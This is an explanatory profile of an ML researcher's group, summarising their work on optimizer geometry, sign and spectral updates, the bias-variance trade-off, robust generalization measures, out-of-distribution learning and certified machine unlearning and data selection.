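| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | Mostly 0.0075 to 0.02 | None |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | Above 0.0018 for most of training | A few, in the first epoch and near the end |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 text | Above 0.05 after the second epoch | None |

They also tested networks that label the parts of aerial photographs. In all these settings, the cosine was almost always positive and stayed fairly steady for most of training. Larger batches raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Deeper networks had slightly higher values, while width and momentum made little difference. Adam gave lower values than SGD, possibly because it moves further along flat directions.

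These cosines are small. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, so nearly all of each step is sideways. But that cosine is still much larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of ten million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003.

A bigger problem is that the end of the path is the sum of the steps, so each step is bound to point slightly towards it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues pointed out that this happens even in a random walk, where the cosine with n steps to go is about 1/√n. With 10,000 steps left that is 0.01, about the same as the values for CIFAR-10. Since a random walk also gives positive cosines, the positive sign is weak evidence that the loss is simple. The steadiness is better evidence, because the cosine climbs sharply towards the end of a random walk but stayed roughly level for most of the networks' training.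 Two artificial losses, one very noisy and one very bumpy, also gave erratic and sometimes negative values, so the method doesn't make every path look smooth.

For each point in training, the measurements also give the step size that would have brought the parameters closest to their final values. On ImageNet, this step size rose and then fell, much like the schedules that engineers had found by trial and error. Nobody can use it to set the step size in advance, because calculating it requires knowing the final values. The paper doesn't establish why neural networks have this geometry, and the benefit of momentum remains unexplained.

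### Sign and spectral updates

The group's most recent work concerns the form of the update. Plain SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. A sign update moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down. A spectral update, the idea behind the optimizer Muon, treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into separate directions, and gives each the same strength.

For example, a gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) acts three times as strongly along the direction (1, 1) as along (1, −1). The sign update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so it acts only along (1, 1). The spectral update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it acts equally along both directions.

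*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025), which comes from outside the group, finds that spectral updates should make more progress than plain gradient steps when the gradient is spread over many directions while the layer's inputs are concentrated in a few. But spectral updates equalize the gradient's directions, which also amplifies the ones that contain little except noise. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026), which is on Mitliagkas's list at Mila, estimates how large a batch has to be to avoid this. If the batch is much too small, the spectral update points in an essentially random direction.

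Engineers now often mix the two types, with sign-like updates for the first and last layers of a language model and spectral updates for the layers in between. They usually make this choice by convention. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026), also on his list, replaces the convention with a measurement. For each layer, it compares how much a spectral step and a sign step can be expected to lower the loss, using the ratio

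R = (guaranteed decrease from a spectral step) / (guaranteed decrease from a sign step)

A high ratio favours the spectral step, and a low ratio favours the sign step. The thresholds depend on the noise. In practice, the method uses a local score that combines the slope of the loss along each proposed step with its curvature in that direction. In a controlled experiment with seven settings, the score picked the better update every time, while a version without curvature picked the wrong one.

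The resulting optimizer, G-Scion, modifies Scion, which fixes the type of update for each layer in advance. On a GPT-2 language model with 31 million parameters, G-Scion started the output layer with spectral updates and later switched it to sign updates. It reached a lower loss on held-out text than Scion, both with and without momentum. Sign updates are the usual choice for the output layer, so the score departed from convention there only early in training. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier, spectral updates at the first and last layers could beat Scion's fixed choice, so the convention for language models does not carry over to every network.

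It is unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger models. The test used a GPT-2 about a quarter the size of the smallest one OpenAI released, and the theory behind the ratio applies only to steps without momentum.

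## What has he contributed on generalization and machine unlearning?

A model can train smoothly and still do badly on new data. Mitliagkas's group began studying this problem soon after he arrived in Montréal, first examining a rule found in most machine learning textbooks.

### Bias and variance

Suppose someone trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and measures the squared error on new examples. The average error splits into three parts:

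error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is what no model could predict. Bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the right answer, and variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. A straight line fitted to a wavy curve has high bias because it misses the waves no matter which sample it is fitted to. A very flexible model can follow the waves, but it can also fit the random quirks of one sample, which raises the variance. According to the textbook trade-off, test error therefore follows a U shape, falling and then rising as models become more flexible.

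In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat extended this rule to neural networks, writing that variance rises with a network's width, or number of hidden units. By 2018 many researchers had found that wider networks had lower test error. That alone does not refute the trade-off, since bias could be falling faster than variance rises. Neal, Mittal and colleagues therefore measured bias and variance separately in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018). They also noticed that the 1992 experiments had not shown the claimed rise in variance. Geman and his co-authors had attributed this to incomplete training and kept the claim.

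The new experiments trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits, images of house numbers, and CIFAR-10. For each width, the group trained 50 networks, each on a resampled version of the training set. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider. The same happened with only 100 training images when the group tuned the step size for each width, but with a single step size, bias did not fall steadily. Variance followed a different pattern when the group made the networks deeper instead of wider.

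Part of the variance comes from the training sample and part from the random numbers used in training, such as the starting parameters. To separate the two, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks per width, varying both the sample and the random seed. The variance due to training fell with width once the networks had more than enough parameters to fit the data. The variance due to sampling rose slowly and then levelled off. The old intuition concerned sampling, so it was partly right, but the variance did not keep rising as expected.

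Linear models show how a rise can stop. With N parameters, m training examples and noise of variance s², the average variance of the predictions at the training inputs is

(N/m)·s² when N is at most m

(r/m)·s² when N is larger than m

where r is the number of independent directions in the data, which cannot exceed m. With 100 examples, going from 10 to 100 parameters raises the variance tenfold, but going from 100 to 10,000 adds nothing. The data say nothing about the extra directions, so gradient descent leaves the parameters there at their starting values. Extending this argument to neural networks requires strong assumptions, chiefly that learning happens in a small set of directions whose number does not grow with the network.

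The trade-off still holds for many other methods, including nearest-neighbour prediction. Working independently at about the same time, Belkin and colleagues found that test error often follows the textbook curve in small models, then falls again once a model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data. They named this pattern double descent. Neal made the paper a chapter of his master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* (2019).

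### Testing generalization measures by their worst cases

Something other than width might predict how well a network generalizes. A generalization measure is a number, computed without test data, that is meant to be higher for networks with a larger generalization gap (test error minus training error). Some measures use the size of the parameters, and others use sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many come from mathematical upper bounds on the gap, but these bounds are usually so loose that only their ranking of networks is useful.

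Jiang and colleagues had compared about 40 measures by how well they ranked networks on average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020), whose eight authors included Mitliagkas and Neal, argued that an average can hide serious failures. A theory meant to explain generalization should not predict the opposite of the actual effect of adding a layer, even if its other predictions are right.

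Their test works like this:

1. Take two training set-ups that differ in one respect, such as three layers instead of four.
2. Train ten networks with each, using different random seeds, and compare all 100 pairs.
3. Discard comparisons in which the difference in generalization is too small to distinguish from chance.
4. Count how often the measure ranks a pair in the wrong order. This fraction is the sign-error, and a coin flip would score 0.5.
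5. Repeat for every such pair of set-ups, and judge the measure by its highest sign-error.

The group applied this to 24 measures, with 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Each measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of set-ups.

Judging a measure by a single failure among thousands of comparisons is severe, so the results for each type of change are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the benefit of more training data. Some based on parameter size did not, because in small, shallow networks they could grow with the amount of data while the real gap shrank. Measures based on parameter size did best when the step size changed. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One of the better measures, based on flatness (the opposite of sharpness), did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to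 five. The effect of width was hard to test because the networks were already so wide that more width hardly mattered, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs showed a difference larger than chance.

### Which measures survive a distribution shift

These tests used new images of the same kind as the training images. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, which Mila lists among Mitliagkas's papers, extended them to distribution shift. The group trained small and medium-sized networks in over 10,000 configurations and evaluated more than 40 measures. Many measures performed substantially differently under the shifts, while a smaller number stayed comparatively stable.

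*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for a narrower setting. It seems to be a revision of the broader benchmark, with overlapping authors and the same starting point, but it covers only CIFAR-10 and versions of its test images with added corruptions or small perturbations. It tests whether measures computed only from ordinary CIFAR-10 data can identify the networks whose accuracy drops least from the training images to the altered ones.

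Sharpness was the most consistent measure and tended to rank networks usefully on both ordinary and altered images. Gradient-based measures and criteria that balance fit against complexity often did better on altered images than on ordinary ones. Calibration measures, which are based on how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated clearly with the drop on corrupted images in only one of the three network types. In that same type, many measures were no better than chance at comparing networks trained with different step sizes, but did much better at comparing networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

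The last test was to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. Regret is 0 if the choice has the smallest drop in its set and 1 if it has the largest.

| How to choose the network | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, adjusted for parameter size | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Least sensitive to small changes in the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
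| Highest accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Best calibration | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 |
| At random | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |
| Lowest loss on held-out ordinary images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 |

Sharpness and input sensitivity ranked highest, but their intervals overlap with that of held-out accuracy, which is much simpler to compute. The table includes only networks with very low training loss, and Nakai and colleagues did not fix that cut-off in advance. A network that does poorly on its training images has less accuracy to lose, so a small drop does not imply high accuracy. All three networks were convolutional image classifiers, so the ranking may not hold for transformers or more natural shifts.

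### Invariance and the information bottleneck

Another approach is to train networks to handle a distribution shift instead of predicting which ones will. Mitliagkas took this approach with Kartik Ahuja, Ethan Caballero, Dinghuai Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Irina Rish in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (NeurIPS 2021).

Classifiers pick up shortcuts. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may rely on the grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. The invariance principle is to train on several environments, such as photographs from different regions, and keep only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. This should rule out grass, because its link to the label "cow" varies between environments, while the link between shape and the label should hold in all of them.

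Ahuja and his co-authors showed that this is not enough when the stable features determine the label completely. If shape alone identifies every cow, a classifier that relies on shape but also gives some weight to grass can still be perfect in every training environment. The invariance principle then does not rule it out, although an unusual background could later cause a mistake. They propose adding an information bottleneck, which favours the classifier whose internal representation carries the least information. The bottleneck removes the information about grass because it adds nothing to training accuracy.

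The method handles shifts in which the misleading features change, even to values never seen in training, but the stable features must stay within the range the training data covered. The paper proves that the problem is impossible without restrictions of this kind. The corruptions in the CIFAR-10 study do not clearly satisfy the condition on stable features, because blurring an image damages its shapes as well as its background. The guarantees are for linear classification.

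### Removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. One reason to do this is that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and deleting the data does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

The surest method is to retrain from scratch without the data, but doing so for every request would be far too expensive for a large model. Approximate removal adjusts the existing model instead, for example with some extra training on the remaining data, in the hope of ending up close to what retraining would have given. Certified removal, as *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) explains, adds a mathematical guarantee of how close. For any set W of possible models, the usual guarantee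 is

P(unlearned model is in W) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in W) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A certificate therefore concerns closeness to retraining. Passing a particular test for leftover data is not enough, a distinction that *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) makes explicit.

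The guarantee compares probabilities, so the training has to be random. Langevin training adds fresh random noise at every step:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t) + σ·ξ(t)

Here g(t) is the gradient on all the data, ξ(t) is a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve, and σ sets the amount of noise. Imagine one run on all the data and another on only the data to be kept. At each step the different gradients pull the runs slightly apart, and the noise blurs the difference. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, use a bound that makes this precise. Written in the symbols above, it is

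D ≤ sum over all steps of η²·‖g_kept − g_all‖² / (2σ²)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and the squared difference is averaged over the possible runs on all the data. Doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter.

The same formula shows why certification harms accuracy. If no example's gradient is longer than B, deleting m of n examples changes the average gradient by at most 2B·m/n. After T steps,

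D ≤ 2T·η²·B²·m² / (n²·σ²)

so deleting ten times as many examples requires ten times as much noise for the same bound. The noise also pushes every parameter away from settings with a low loss. In a model with ten million parameters, the noise in a single step has a length of about 3,000σ.

*Langevin Unlearning* (2024), by Chien, Wang, Chen and Li, reduces the remaining difference by continuing the noisy training on the kept data alone. If ε(0) is the privacy loss at the start, then after K steps

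ε(K) ≤ ε(0)·exp(−K·R/α)

where R is a positive rate that depends on the problem and α is a setting of the divergence they use. The loss shrinks exponentially, and the result does not require a convex loss. But R can be small, and the procedure is worthwhile only if K is far smaller than the number of steps needed for retraining, as *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) points out.

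Mitliagkas wrote *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* (ICML 2026) with Inane, Quirion and Dziugaite. Earlier analyses assumed that any training example might have to be deleted. The paper introduced Asymmetric Langevin Unlearning, which mixes private data with public data that is exempt from deletion. The group proved that this reduces the computation needed for unlearning without requiring more noise.

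The bound above gives a simplified explanation. Adding p public examples replaces n with n + p, while the number of deletions stays the same. With as many public examples as private ones, half the noise gives the same bound, and with nine times as many, a tenth of the noise is enough. The benefit is greatest for large deletion requests, where the noise would otherwise ruin the model.

The public data must meet two conditions. It has to resemble the private data, since otherwise the model partly learns the wrong task, and the paper quantifies how much this can reduce performance. It also has to be permanently exempt, which is a stronger requirement than being publicly available, because a photograph on an open website can still be someone's personal data.

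Mitliagkas also co-wrote the report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), with Eleni Triantafillou and others. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove the influence of some training photographs from a model that estimated people's ages from their faces. The organizers scored each entry on how closely its models resembled ones retrained without those photographs and on how accurate they remained. The best entries beat existing algorithms, and their ranking stayed stable under several variations in scoring. The scores are empirical, so a high score does not guarantee that the photographs' influence was removed.

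### Choosing data to keep

Data selection, which is close to the reverse of unlearning, aims to find a small part of the training set that gives nearly as good a model as the whole. Inane and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm cannot find the best such part.

Suppose there are n training examples, the algorithm may keep a fraction λ of them, and it can check its choices on v separate validation examples. For any λ below one third and large enough n, there are classification problems on which the full data gives an error close to zero, and so does some subset of the permitted size. Yet for every combination of selection algorithm and learning method, at least one of these problems forces an average error of at least

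[λ·(1/3 − λ)² / 264] · n/(n + v)

More training data does not remove this error. Only a validation set that grows faster than the training set can.

The proof depends on the algorithm not knowing which examples matter. The problems have about n rare categories, linked so that some labels can be worked out from others, but the test uses only a hidden selection of these categories. Someone who knew the selection could keep just the examples needed to answer the test, but an algorithm that doesn't know it has to preserve the labels of nearly all the categories. The links make about two thirds of that information redundant, so an algorithm allowed to keep less than a third of the examples has to lose some information that isn't redundant.

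The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the error it establishes is tiny. For an algorithm that keeps 10% of the data and has no validation set, the formula gives about one mistake in 50,000, and the construction needs about 34 billion different labels. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting how well selection works on ordinary datasets.

Inane and colleagues propose a more modest goal, which they call faithfulness: training on the subset should give nearly the same distribution of models as training on everything. The bound from the unlearning section applies directly, with the selected subset as the kept data. If G is its right-hand side, then for any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy on a rare group,

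difference in average score ≤ √(G/2)

Computing G requires only training data, and one full training run is enough to estimate it for every candidate subset. Finding the subset with the lowest G is NP-hard, so the algorithm improves a subset one swap at a time. It drops the example that contributes most to the difference in gradients, adds the one that best counteracts it, and keeps the swap only if G falls. On the hard problems in the theorem, G is large and the guarantee is not useful.

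The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three types of network. For subsets with 10% of the data, the estimated bound correlated with the actual loss of accuracy at 0.98 in one test and 0.80 in another. The subsets chosen by one existing method, EL2N, were far worse than the rest, which may have raised these correlations. The swap algorithm was about as accurate as six existing methods, with no consistent lead. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 69.6% accuracy with 10% of the data and 87.0% with 40%. It improved accuracy by 2.6 points when it started from EL2N's subsets, but made no difference when it started from those of three other methods, including random selection. The guarantee covers only Langevin training, so it does not apply to these accuracy figures, which came from networks trained with SGD.
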